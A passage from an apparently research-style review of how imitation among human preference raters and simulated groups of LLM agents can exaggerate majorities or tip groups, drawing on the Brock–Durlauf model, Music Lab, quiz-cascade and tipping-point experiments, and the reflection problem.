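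The request worked reasonably well. Opening reviewers had given an average score of 4.03 in the first set and 2.76 in the second. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first set and 25% in the second, although the first set should have had the higher rate if reviewers followed the first speaker. The difference could easily be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 points fewer acceptances in the first set to 1 point more. The results rule out all but a small advantage from asking a favourable reviewer to go first. The advantage from actually having a favourable reviewer open could be about twice as large, because the request changed who opened the discussion for fewer than half the papers.

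Reviewers in the trial may still have influenced each other, because everyone could read all the reviews before the discussion began and the researchers varied only the order of speaking. Scores moved closer together in both sets, and their spread fell by about a fifth. Reviewers who spoke first moved about 20% of the way towards the average initial score if they were favourable, and about 26% if they were unfavourable. Reviewers may have been imitating each other, but good arguments or the paper authors' replies to the reviews may also have persuaded them.

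The trial also does not rule out the amplification that occurs in the Brock–Durlauf model. The average score across all papers barely changed, but this could happen even if well-liked papers gained support and unpopular ones lost it. To detect that, the researchers would have had to compare score changes among papers that started with different averages.

An assigned first speaker may also have less influence than a volunteer. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a 1992 laboratory study in which randomly chosen first speakers swayed their groups much less than people who chose to speak first. Unlike the ICML reviewers, those groups knew the choice was random. In a raters' chat room, the first speakers are usually volunteers, and the others may not have recorded a label yet.

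They also describe an experiment from 2000 in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of hospital care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between members of different pairs, so the reviewers had not moved towards a common standard. A developer who measures agreement only among raters who talk to each other could mistake the increased agreement for an improvement in quality.

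### Why a machine's suggestion is different

Many annotators now start from a label suggested by AI. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied 2,784 people who checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and put errors in some. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules of the task. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no significant difference to how people treated later ones.

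The 31% doesn't measure how strongly people followed the suggestions, because every participant saw one and many might have misapplied the rules without it. The task also had correct answers, unlike many preference labels, which depend on taste.

Even a precise measure of raters' trust in AI would not estimate J, the strength of imitation among raters. A rater who follows a colleague can influence others in turn, and this feedback makes several stable outcomes possible. A fixed AI suggestion creates no such feedback because it doesn't change when raters accept it. In the Brock–Durlauf model, it acts like a change in the private preference h, so any agreement it produces comes from a common cause rather than imitation. Feedback would arise if developers retrained the AI on the labels it had influenced, but it would take as long as the retraining.

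### From these slopes to preference labels

The table lists the estimates. The last column shows what would happen to a private majority of 55% in a large group that followed the Brock–Durlauf model with each row's slope.

| Experiment | What people saw | Estimated slope at an even split | A 55% private majority becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical answers, Burghardt and colleagues (2020) | "Most popular" label | 0.14 to 0.28 | 56% to 57% |
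| Text answers, Burghardt and colleagues (2019) | Vote scores, highest on top | At least 0.4, perhaps 0.84 or more | 58% to 72% or more |
| Paintings, Dvorak and colleagues | Two peers' choices | 0.52 | 60% |
| Paintings, with reward | Same | 0.14 | 56% |
| Paintings, with punishment | Same | 0.86 | 73% |
| Knowledge questions, Dvorak and colleagues | Two peers' choices | 0.99 | 80% |
| Knowledge questions, with reward | Same | 0.58 | 61% |
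| Knowledge questions, with punishment | Same | 1.16 | 87% |

The rows for text answers and paintings are the most relevant to subjective comparisons of text. They suggest that imitation would probably exaggerate a majority among raters without creating a second stable outcome. The exaggeration could still be serious, because at a slope of 0.86 a developer would see 73% support for an answer that only 55% of raters privately prefer.

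The one estimate of βJ above 1, at 1.16, would allow jumps only when private opinion is almost evenly split. At that value, two stable outcomes coexist only while the share of people who would privately choose a given label is between about 48% and 52%. If the true value were 0.2 higher, the range would widen to about 44% to 56%. Both ranges are based on answers to factual questions, with a penalty for one person in each group, and assume that people would respond to a crowd as they do to two peers.

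The slope could be higher or lower for raters than for the participants in these experiments, who were mostly strangers and left after making a few choices. Raters may work together for weeks, know whose judgement they trust and depend on the job, which could strengthen imitation. On the news site, the effect of altered scores depended on whether users were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies. Imitation could also be weaker among raters, because they may suspect their colleagues of copying each other, whereas the students in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues knew that their peers had chosen independently.

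The experiments also measured influence only on the item people were looking at, whereas a convention has to carry over from one pair of responses to the next. Some evidence suggests that this doesn't happen easily. In *Working in Pairs*, workers who had discussed tasks with a partner did no better when they later worked alone on tasks of the same type. In a further experiment on judging the nutritional content of food, workers improved only when the later tasks involved related concepts and an expert had given them feedback, and the improvement probably came from the feedback. But these tasks had correct answers, and the researchers measured accuracy. A convention such as preferring shorter answers might carry over more easily, because raters don't need to learn a skill to follow it.

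## Experiments on whether whole groups tip

In experiments that show people others' judgements, most people respond too weakly for a large group to have two stable outcomes. That conclusion is inferred from data on individuals, but researchers have also tested groups directly by letting people see what earlier members of their group chose and recording what the whole group ends up choosing.

These experiments can show four effects of imitation, each harder to establish than the last. Imitation can widen the gap between popular and unpopular options, make the result depend on chance events early on (path dependence), give a group two stable outcomes, and make a group jump from one stable outcome to the other when conditions pass a tipping point. The evidence for wider gaps and path dependence is good. The evidence for two stable outcomes comes from small groups guessing at facts, and the clearest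 jumps come from experiments that paid people to agree.

### Music Lab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the best-known experiment, usually called Music Lab. On a website built for the study, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split into eight separate groups and also saw how often earlier participants in their own group had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each group.

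Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. Each time, about 1,400 people chose independently and about 700 joined each parallel group. In the first run, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the groups that saw download counts also saw the most popular songs listed first, which made the counts much harder to ignore.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have the same number of downloads and close to 1 when a single song has them all. They measured unpredictability as the average difference between a song's share of downloads in one group and its share in another. The approximate values in the table come from *Of Songs and Men* (Borghesi and Bouchaud, 2006), which later fitted a model to the results. The middle row follows from the Gini coefficient.

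| | No counts | Counts, random order | Counts, ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Average gap between two songs in one group | 0.9 points | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Average gap for one song between two groups | 0.45 points | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

The average song had 2.1% of downloads, so a gap of 1.3 points between groups is large. Even groups without counts differed by 0.45 points, because each song received only about 20 downloads in a group of 700. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

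The two runs are not perfectly comparable because the second drew on different parts of the recruiting website, and 74% of its participants were female, compared with 36% in the first. The ranked list also put popular songs where people were more likely to click them, so some of its effect came from position rather than from the counts.

### Influence on attention

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012) and found that social influence affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Influence that only directs attention would matter little to raters, who have to read both answers. But Hogg and Lerman found that visible votes made workers more likely to recommend a science story even after they had opened the full text.

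A failed replication fits the attention explanation. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) reports that Antenore and colleagues repeated Music Lab with only ten songs in a supervised computer lab and found no evidence of social influence. Epstein and colleagues argue that participants had time to try every song, so they didn't need the counts to decide where to start. A rater comparing two answers is more like these participants than like a teenager facing 48 unknown songs.

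Epstein and colleagues reproduced the original pattern with pictures of imaginary animals that an AI had made by blending real species. Showing vote counts raised the Gini coefficient by about 0.08 and the average gap between groups by about one percentage point. But the 549 voters were split into 16 groups, with only about 34 in each. The researchers had planned for 1,000 participants and changed their measure of unpredictability when fewer took part. Popular pictures also appeared larger, so some voters may have responded to size.

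### Path dependence without tipping

Parallel groups can settle at different shares without having two stable outcomes. The standard illustration is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. Early draws permanently affect the share, but it never tips. A group would behave this way if people copied earlier choices in exact proportion, so that the response slope was 1 at every share.

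With a slope below 1, the effect of early choices eventually disappears, but this can take a very long time if people see a running total. *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (Hino, Irie and colleagues, 2015) shows that with a slope of 0.8, the first choice still has 40% of its earlier effect after the number of choices grows a hundredfold. If people saw only the latest round of choices instead, about 11% of a chance lead would remain after ten rounds. Music Lab displayed running totals, so its groups could have stayed different for a long time even with only one stable outcome. A chance lead would fade faster among raters who pick up their colleagues' current habits in a chat room.

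### A critical value for the songs

Borghesi and Bouchaud tried to determine whether imitation in Music Lab was strong enough to keep large groups apart permanently. In their model, a participant downloads a song if

F + h + 48J(s − 1/48) > 0.

F is the song's general appeal, h is the participant's personal taste, and s is the song's share of all downloads. A song with the average share, 1/48, gets no social boost, and one with twice that share gets a boost of J. The unit is the standard deviation of a person's taste for particular songs.

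They estimated J at about 0.17 when the songs appeared in random order and 0.30 when they appeared in a ranked list. For an infinitely large group, they calculated a critical value of about 0.29. Parallel groups would end up with identical shares if J were below this value, but differences between them would persist if it were above. The ranked list therefore seems to have brought imitation close to the critical point.

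Here, a J of 0.30 means that doubling an average song's share raises its appeal by 0.30 standard deviations of taste. This J isn't comparable to the imitation strength βJ in the Brock–Durlauf model, whose threshold is 1, so a value of 0.30 doesn't mean that participants were 30% of the way to tipping.

The closeness of 0.30 to 0.29 also depends on assumptions. Borghesi and Bouchaud assumed that appeal and taste follow normal distributions, and they ignored the separate decision to listen to a song. Several combinations of settings fitted the independent condition, and the critical value changes with them. They give no margin of error for either number. The model also implies that people download more songs when imitation is stronger, which didn't happen. Participants who saw counts downloaded 1.2 songs on average in the first run and 1.4 in the second, compared with 1.1 and 1.5 for those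 who didn't see them.

Group size makes the critical value hard to test. In simulated groups of 700, unpredictability is above zero even without imitation and rises smoothly as J passes 0.29. The threshold becomes visible only in much larger groups. Even if Music Lab crossed the threshold, the model predicts that differences between groups would grow gradually from zero, without a sudden jump in any group.

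### False popularity

A more direct way to look for a second stable outcome is to push a group towards an option it likes less and see if it stays there. Salganik and Watts (2008) did this in *Leading the Herd Astray*, with 12,207 participants. After an initial period, they reversed the download counts in two groups, so that the most popular song appeared least popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the best songs regained their popularity in the long run.

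In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) examined how far this recovery had gone. In one group, the second half of participants after the reversal downloaded the best song 75 times and the worst song 74 times. In the other group, the counts were 99 and 58. So the best song had caught up, even though it had started at the bottom of a long list.

Van de Rijt also found a recovery in the original Music Lab data by comparing each group's ranking of the songs with the ranking by people who saw no counts. With the songs in random order, the average correlation rose from 0.63 in the first half of downloads to 0.78 in the second. Independent groups of the same size would have reached about 0.79. With the ranked list, the average rose from 0.57 to 0.66, short of the 0.75 expected without influence. One of the eight groups with a ranked list moved slightly further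 from the independent ranking. The experiment ended too early to show whether the remaining differences would disappear.

To follow the process for longer, van de Rijt asked 5,068 people on Mechanical Turk to choose between two options on seven questions about topics such as wallpaper, music and environmental proposals. On each question, between 59% and 69% of those who saw no counts preferred the same option. In the main condition, the less popular option started with a false lead of about 93% to 7%, and about 3,500 people then answered each question. The first hundred chose the falsely popular option about half the time. Later participants chose that option less often as its lead shrank, and the other option won on all seven questions.

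In the Brock–Durlauf model, a false lead can last against private majorities of this size only if βJ is above about 1.5 to 1.8. A group with a βJ of 1.2 could therefore correct itself on all seven questions and still get stuck when private opinion is evenly split. But the first hundred participants' choices imply a βJ of only roughly 0.4, which is too low for two stable outcomes on any question.

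The false lead did last on two questions when van de Rijt restricted what people could choose. Participants saw only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same option, the computer recorded it automatically. Raters always see both answers, but a similar restriction could arise if reviewers changed minority labels to match the majority before other raters saw the results.

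### Quiz questions with a running tally

The strongest evidence that groups can get stuck comes from questions whose answers most people don't know. Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2011), in *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment*, gave students two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether a mosquito or a honeybee beats its wings faster. In the larger of two experiments, 104 students formed two groups of 52 and answered 120 questions one after another. Each student first answered alone, then saw the choices of some earlier students, and finally saw the full tally. Students earned money for correct answers, not for agreement.

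The tally pushed groups towards extremes. When students answered alone, 125 of the 240 sets of answers were between 35% and 65% correct. With the full tally, only 27 were in that range, while 62 were at most 35% correct and 104 were more than 85% correct.

Mori and colleagues explain this with two types of voter. Independent voters know the answer and ignore the tally. Herders don't know the answer and copy other voters, but would guess at random if they were alone. If 30% of students get a question wrong when alone, about 60% must be herders, because half of all guesses are right. Wrong majorities became much more common as the proportion of herders rose. With the tally on display, the majority was wrong in none of 33 cases when about 42% of students were herders, in 2 of 45 at 63%, in 9 of 46 at 79% and in 16 of 43 at 97%.

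The researchers then estimated how copying voters respond to the share x of earlier votes for an option:

P(choosing the option) = ½[1 + 0.761 tanh(3.80(x − ½))].

This is the S-shaped curve of the Brock–Durlauf model with a βJ of 1.9, flattened as if 24% of copying voters ignored the tally and guessed. Its slope at an even split is about 1.45, well above the threshold of 1. Hisakado and Mori (2012), in *Two kinds of Phase transitions in a Voting model*, show that the vote share in a very large group obeys the same equation as the model of a magnet on which the Brock–Durlauf model is based.

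When fewer than an estimated 93.4% of voters copy, every large group ends up near the same result, with a correct majority (the "one-peak phase"). Above that threshold, some groups settle on the right answer and others on the wrong one (the "two-peaks phase"). At the threshold, only about 53% of people would answer correctly alone, and the formula gives stable outcomes of about 35% and 84% correct. If slightly more people knew the answer, the lower outcome would disappear and a group stuck there would move towards 84%. With a running tally, the move would be slow because each new vote changes the total very little.

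The threshold is so high because all the independent voters vote the same way. If they were evenly divided, as they might be on a question of taste, the same copying rule would produce two stable outcomes when only about 69% of voters copied. But people might copy less on questions of taste, since the tally gives them no information about a correct answer.

The students' answers alone don't establish the threshold. Groups of 52 often settled on a wrong majority below it, though these cases gradually disappeared in simulations with up to a million voters. Mori and colleagues saw no clear sign of a transition in the experimental results, and they acknowledge that their conclusion "relies heavily on the results of the simulation study".

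The two peaks could also arise because they combine results from many different questions. With 52 students, the share who answer a question correctly on their own has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Students may therefore lean slightly towards the wrong answer on a question that appears evenly balanced, and imitation would enlarge that lean even if the group had only one stable outcome.

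### Guessing which urn

Hino and colleagues avoided this problem with a task in which they controlled what each person knew. In their main experiment, 307 students guessed which of two urns the computer had selected. Each student saw the tally of earlier guesses and the colour of one ball from the selected urn. The ball indicated the correct urn 56%, 67%, 78% or 89% of the time, depending on the version. In each run, between about 50 and 63 students guessed in turn. The researchers did 200 runs at each of the three lower percentages and 400 at 89%.

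With the weakest clue, the response curve crossed the diagonal three times, as it does when a group has two stable outcomes. With the 67% clue, the curve just touched the diagonal at the lower end, and with stronger clues it seemed to cross only once. When clues were weak, students were about 25 percentage points more likely to be right if the first student had been right, even after dozens of guesses.

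This is better evidence for two stable outcomes than the quiz, because every repetition with the same clue strength was equally difficult. But Hino and colleagues relied on simulations to extend the results beyond about 60 people. They estimate that they would need about 1,600 repetitions to confirm that groups with the best clue have only one stable outcome.

In an earlier urn experiment by Goeree and colleagues, by contrast, the wrong majority would have shrunk over time. Van de Rijt's reanalysis found that when about 90% of earlier participants had chosen the wrong urn, only 77% of the next ones did. Goeree's participants saw earlier guesses in order, while Hino's students saw only totals, and Mori and colleagues note that the order contains much more information. A developer who shows raters each other's labels might therefore do less harm by showing them in the order they arrived.

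Payment also changes how people copy. In *Collective Adoption of Max-Min Strategy in an Information Cascade Voting Experiment* (Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi, 2012), students answered quiz questions under two payment rules. One paid a fixed amount for a correct answer, and the other paid more if few earlier students had chosen it. Under the second rule, students who copied chose an option roughly in proportion to its share of earlier answers when that share was between 25% and 75%. Groups became less lopsided, and the number of cases with fewer than 15% correct answers fell from 38 to 7 out of 240. But the majority was wrong almost as often, in 22 of the 167 cases the researchers analysed, compared with 25 under the first rule.

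### Jumps that experimenters cause

Other researchers have made groups abandon an established convention. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) had people in groups of 20 to 30 interact in pairs and paid them when they chose the same name for a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people instructed to insist on a different one. Groups adopted the new name when this committed minority reached about 25% of the group, but not when it was smaller.

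In the Brock–Durlauf model, the committed minority needed to tip a group grows with βJ, so the 25% figure is not a general constant. If a very large group has no private preference but has settled on one option, a committed minority of about 9% is enough to shift it to the other option when βJ is 1.5, 16% when βJ is 2, and 24% when βJ is 3.

In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) changed the payoffs instead. Participants gained more and more from abandoning an old norm but were penalized for failing to conform. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the norm. Many groups kept a harmful norm after a change would have benefited them, which resembles the persistence that the Brock–Durlauf model predicts before a tipping point.

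These experiments show that groups can tip when conformity is valuable enough. They don't show that people copy each other strongly enough to tip a group without being paid to agree, because the researchers rewarded agreement. The researchers also triggered the changes, using people who followed instructions in Centola's groups and new payoffs in Andreoni's.

A new guideline could work in a similar way among raters. If a few raters were trained in it and applied it consistently, they would act as a committed minority, and their colleagues might follow. The shift would then start with a common cause and spread by imitation.

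### What a test on raters would need

The table lists the strongest result from each line of research.

| Experiment | People per group | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|
| Music Lab | About 700 | Larger differences between songs, and path dependence |
| Two-option choices, van de Rijt | About 3,500 | False leads disappeared unless access to options was restricted |
| Quiz questions, Mori and colleagues | 31 to 52 | Wrong majorities, with two stable outcomes in simulations |
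| Urn guesses, Hino and colleagues | About 50 to 63 | A response curve with two stable outcomes when clues were weak |
| Naming pictures, Centola and colleagues | 20 to 30 | Jumps caused by a committed minority, with pay for agreement |

None of these experiments changed private preferences slowly in one direction and then back without paying people to agree. A developer could do this with raters by running several parallel groups that see each other's vote shares and others that see none. The developer would make cautious answers slightly better each week, then gradually reverse the improvement. If imitation were above the threshold, only the groups that see vote shares would show hysteresis, with support for cautious answers jumping up at one level of quality and falling back at another.

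The steps in quality would have to be small because, with a βJ of 1.2, two stable outcomes coexist only while the private share is between about 47% and 53%. The developer would therefore need to measure private preferences to within one or two percentage points, which takes at least 1,000 independent labels at each step. The developer would also have to hold each level of quality long enough for the groups to settle. Otherwise, a delay in the raters' response could look like hysteresis.

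## Simulated groups of AI agents

Researchers can measure an AI agent's response curve far more precisely than a person's. In these studies, an agent is a copy of a language model that reads a prompt, such as a list of its peers' opinions, and replies with a choice. Researchers can repeat a prompt hundreds of times, changing only the share of peers who favour an option. They can then let many agents respond to each other, test whether the curve predicts the group's behaviour, and rerun the group. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, point out that an agent given the same prompt behaves the same way alone and in a group, whereas people may behave differently outside the laboratory.

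The simulations test whether a response curve measured on individuals is enough to predict a group's stable outcomes and sudden jumps. They don't show how strongly human raters imitate each other. An agent's imitation strength depends on the language model and the wording of the prompt, so there is no reason to expect it to match a human rater's.

### How closely agents follow a majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, showed one randomly chosen agent at a time the current opinions of all the others and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The opinions were meaningless letters, and the researchers kept swapping them at random to cancel out any liking for one letter. For nine of the ten language models they tested, the chance of choosing an option was close to

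P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the average choice in the group. This is the Brock–Durlauf rule without a private preference. Their β plays the part of the imitation strength βJ, so the threshold for two stable outcomes is again 1.

For most models, β fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group quickly becomes unanimous only if β is above about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. They call the group size at which β drops below this threshold the critical group size. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

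Beyond the critical size, a group can still have two stable outcomes. Llama's β is about 1.7 at 30 agents. By the Brock–Durlauf equation, a large group with that β would settle with about 96% of agents on one side. The second stable outcome would disappear only if β fell to 1.

### Weak majorities in long lists

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement with six models and traced the decline in β to how agents read the list. When 75% of peers held an opinion, agents followed them every time, however long the list was. With longer lists, some models followed slight majorities less reliably, which lowered their β. When Itkin added the exact tally to the prompt, GPT-4o's β stopped falling.

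Itkin concludes that the critical size reflects a limit of perception. But GPT-4o's β also stayed flat when Itkin asked the agent only which opinion was more common. De Marzo and colleagues (2025) had likewise found that most models identified the majority in a list of 501 letters about as well as in a list of 51. The models therefore seem able to detect slight majorities in long lists, but don't always do so when asked to pick an opinion.

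The critical sizes in the two papers aren't comparable, because Itkin defines critical size as the group size at which β falls to 1. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9 in groups of every size, so its critical size is infinite by this definition but would be about 45 by the earlier one.

The lesson for experiments on raters is that the strength of imitation depends partly on how the experiment displays other raters' choices. Raters who see an exact tally might respond to a 52% majority that they would not notice in a chat room.

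### Predicting where a group tips

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the meaningless letters with 100 pairs of real opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. They fitted the response curves of nine language models with

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here h is the agent's own bias, measured in the same units as the average choice, m. A bias of 0.2 towards an opinion has the same effect as a rise of 0.2 in m, which is a rise of ten percentage points in the share of peers who support that opinion. This is the full Brock–Durlauf rule, with β again standing for βJ.

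The fitted values of β and h determine whether a second stable outcome exists. With Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs had values in the range that predicts one. The researchers tested this prediction by starting groups with about 95% of agents on the side that the model didn't favour. Groups inside the predicted range mostly stayed on that side, and groups outside it moved to the favoured side.

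The researchers also made groups jump by adding stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion. In one case, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 to the opposite side, and the group stayed there after they were removed. For a pair outside the range, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. When the researchers slowly varied the number and direction of stubborn agents, the group showed hysteresis, and it jumped close to the points that the fitted curves predicted.

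These groups showed every behavior the Brock–Durlauf model describes, but they met its assumptions by design. Each agent saw everyone's opinion and had no memory, so its choice could depend on little except m. Baumann and Starnini note that a prediction should succeed under such conditions if the researchers measured everything the agents respond to.

In their own study, agents decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. If 2 out of 10 had, an agent shared the post at most 1% of the time. If 20 out of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions based only on the proportion of accounts that had shared a post misjudged how many initial sharers it needed to spread widely. Predictions that also used the number of accounts were close to the simulated results. People could also respond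 differently to the same proportion in a larger group, so a response slope measured with two peers, as in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, might not apply to a team of 40 raters.

In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), groups of 32 agents judged whether claims were true. The weights agents gave to each other's messages carried over from one set of claims to another, but their private leanings did not. If raters behaved similarly, a developer could estimate imitation strength once but would have to measure private preferences separately for each kind of answer.

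### Music Lab with AI agents

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, the experiment in which people saw how often others had downloaded each song. The study used 13 language models, 168,480 agents and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents saw no counts. Eight parallel groups of 720 saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, with the songs in random order, and eight more saw the songs ranked by popularity.

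The counts changed every model's recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each group's recommendations departed from those of agents that saw no counts. The average departure was about nine times that of people in the original experiment when songs were in random order, and about four times when they were ranked. The human groups mostly corrected themselves over time, but the AI groups moved either towards or away from the independent ranking. With a ranked list, their average change was close to zero.

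The table shows how well two other sets of choices predicted songs' popularity, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer.

| Correlation | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| With independent choices, random order | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| With independent choices, ranked list | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| First 30 participants with later ones, random order | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
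| First 30 participants with later ones, ranked list | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

By this measure, reasoning models stayed at least as close to independent judgement as people did. The rows on early choices probably exaggerate the difference between people and AI. Thirty agents could make up to 120 recommendations, while 30 people made only about 40 downloads, so chance affected the human figures more.

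Hashemi and colleagues compare the agents with people only qualitatively, because the people listened to the songs, decided how many to try and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. The counts also had less effect when each agent read 12 sets of lyrics instead of four, although the main patterns remained. This suggests that the counts influenced the agents partly by affecting which songs they chose to read, an effect that wouldn't apply to raters.

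More capable models generally followed the counts less, whereas De Marzo and colleagues (2025) had found that more capable models follow majorities more closely. The agents in that earlier study chose between meaningless letters and had no other information, while the agents in the Music Lab study could judge the lyrics. Capable models may therefore rely on the majority mainly when they lack better information. If so, a single imitation strength for each model would be misleading, just as a single value of βJ for each rater would be if raters imitate more on close calls.

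### Agents that exchange reasons

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 10,000 groups of AI agents, usually with 32 agents each. The agents chose between two answers to a maths problem, or agreed or disagreed with a political statement. Over eight rounds, they sent each other short messages giving their choice and a reason for it, as raters in a chat room can, and they could change their minds. Each agent had a different persona or area of expertise, and its prompt listed messages from friendly and unfriendly contacts separately.

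El and colleagues fitted a rule in which the log-odds of an agent's next answer are the sum of its own leaning and the influence of its contacts. They estimated the leaning from the text of the persona and the question. The influence had three strengths: one for any contact, one for the extra pull of a friendly contact, and one for the push of an unfriendly one.

They then tested the rule on questions they hadn't used to fit it, scoring it so that always predicting no change from one round to the next would be 50% accurate. Across four language models, the rule predicted agents' next answers with 75–86% accuracy. Given only the opening opinions, it predicted answers over all eight rounds with 61–77% accuracy. With GPT-4o mini, on kinds of network absent from the fitting data, it was 85–98% accurate for the next answer and 60–89% accurate over eight rounds.

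A simpler rule, in which agents respond to the average of the whole group as in the Brock–Durlauf model, predicted only about 54–74% of next answers. This is unsurprising, since agents heard only from their contacts and some contacts were unfriendly. The result suggests that records of who talks to whom could be very important for predicting raters' choices.

The fitted rule predicted the mix of outcomes better than the outcome of any one group. Its estimates of the shares of groups that would keep their first majority, reverse it or stay split were off by about three percentage points on average for maths problems and five for political statements. But when El and colleagues reran a group with the same agents, question and network, it often ended differently. Chance also matters in simpler settings. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Is the Influencer?* that when copies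 of one model had to settle on a meaningless label, a different label could win each time.

The rule also leaves out the content of the messages. On maths problems, friendly contacts with the correct answer had more influence than those with the wrong one, so part of what looks like social influence under the rule may be persuasion by good arguments. A developer who fitted a similar rule to raters in a chat room would face the same ambiguity.

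### Agreement from a shared bias

In the Music Lab study, the agents concentrated their recommendations on a few songs even when they saw no counts. The average Gini coefficient was 0.45 for the agents and 0.19 for people. Agents that run on the same language model have similar tastes, so they can agree without influencing each other.

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how much of a group's agreement comes from such shared biases. The study placed copies of three small open models on a square grid. Each agent saw the "yes" or "no" of its four neighbours and chose its own state. De Nobili then fitted

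log-odds of "yes" = 2(bias + coupling × k),

where k is the number of neighbours saying "yes" minus the number saying "no". At the lowest temperature setting, which makes a model's replies least random, Llama 3.1 8B had a bias of about 2.8 and a coupling of about 0.35. By this formula, an agent whose four neighbours all say "no" still says "yes" about 94% of the time. Without the bias, it would do so only about 6% of the time. The other two models had even weaker couplings, and one barely responded to its neighbours at all.

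To expose the bias, De Nobili swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" in half the runs. With two of the models, the groups then settled on the opposite side, because the agents were following the word "yes". The final state of these grids alone could be mistaken for the result of agents persuading each other. De Marzo and colleagues (2025) had avoided the same problem by using meaningless letters, which helps explain why their agents seem so much more responsive to each other. De Nobili also found that changing the prompt could greatly alter the balance between bias and coupling.

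De Nobili argues that agreement is more informative when it comes from mutual influence than from a shared bias, but agents that copy each other don't provide independent evidence either. The distinction is more useful for predicting what a group will do. A group that agrees through imitation can suddenly switch to the opposite answer, while one that agrees because of a strong shared bias will return to the same answer after a disturbance.

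For raters, the closest equivalent to swapping the labels is swapping the order of the two answers on the screen. This would reveal a shared habit of choosing whichever answer comes first, but not a shared preference for long answers, because an answer is the same length in either position. To find out whether imitation contributes to that kind of agreement, a developer would need labels for the same pairs from similar raters who had no contact with their colleagues.

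## Telling imitation from a common cause in label records

Suppose 50% of a project's labels favour the cautious answer on Monday and 70% do on Tuesday. A new guideline, a chatbot that writes better refusals, or imitation past a tipping point could explain the jump, and it usually isn't possible to tell which from the labels alone.

### The reflection problem

The main difficulty is that people in a group often behave alike, but the group's average may simply reflect what its members have in common. The economist Charles Manski described this in 1993 and called it the reflection problem. *Identification of Social Interactions* (Blume, Durlauf and colleagues, 2010) sets out when researchers can overcome it.

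In two hypothetical workplaces, more experienced raters are more cautious. In the first, raters don't imitate each other, but working beside experienced colleagues makes them more careful, whatever those colleagues choose. A rater's chance of choosing the cautious answer is 20%, plus 2 percentage points for each year of the rater's own experience and 2 for each year of the team's average experience. In the second, the team's average experience has no direct effect, but raters do imitate each other. The chance is 10%, plus 2 percentage points for each year of the rater's own experience, plus half the team's share of cautious choices.

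In both workplaces, a team that averages five years of experience makes the cautious choice 40% of the time, and a member of that team with three years of experience makes it 36% of the time. The two rules also give the same rates for every other team and rater, so no amount of data on experience and choices could distinguish them.

One way to tell imitation from a common cause is to find something that changes a rater's own choices but can affect colleagues only through those choices. For example, a developer could privately train a few randomly chosen raters to be more cautious. If their untrained colleagues then became more cautious too, imitation would be the likely reason, provided the trained raters hadn't passed on the training itself.

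### Why a curved response helps

The two workplaces are indistinguishable because every effect in them is linear. The Brock–Durlauf model is nonlinear because imitation adds less as a group approaches unanimity.

Suppose raters privately become more cautious as users' requests become more dangerous. Without imitation, the log-odds of a cautious choice might rise in a straight line with the danger. Imitation makes them rise steeply where opinion is divided and more gently where most raters agree. If βJ is 0.8, a change that moves the private share from 50% to 55% shifts the group's log-odds about four times as much as it would without imitation, while a change that moves it from 80% to 85% shifts them only about 1.2 times as much. A developer who observed many groups over a wide range of danger could estimate J from this change in slope.

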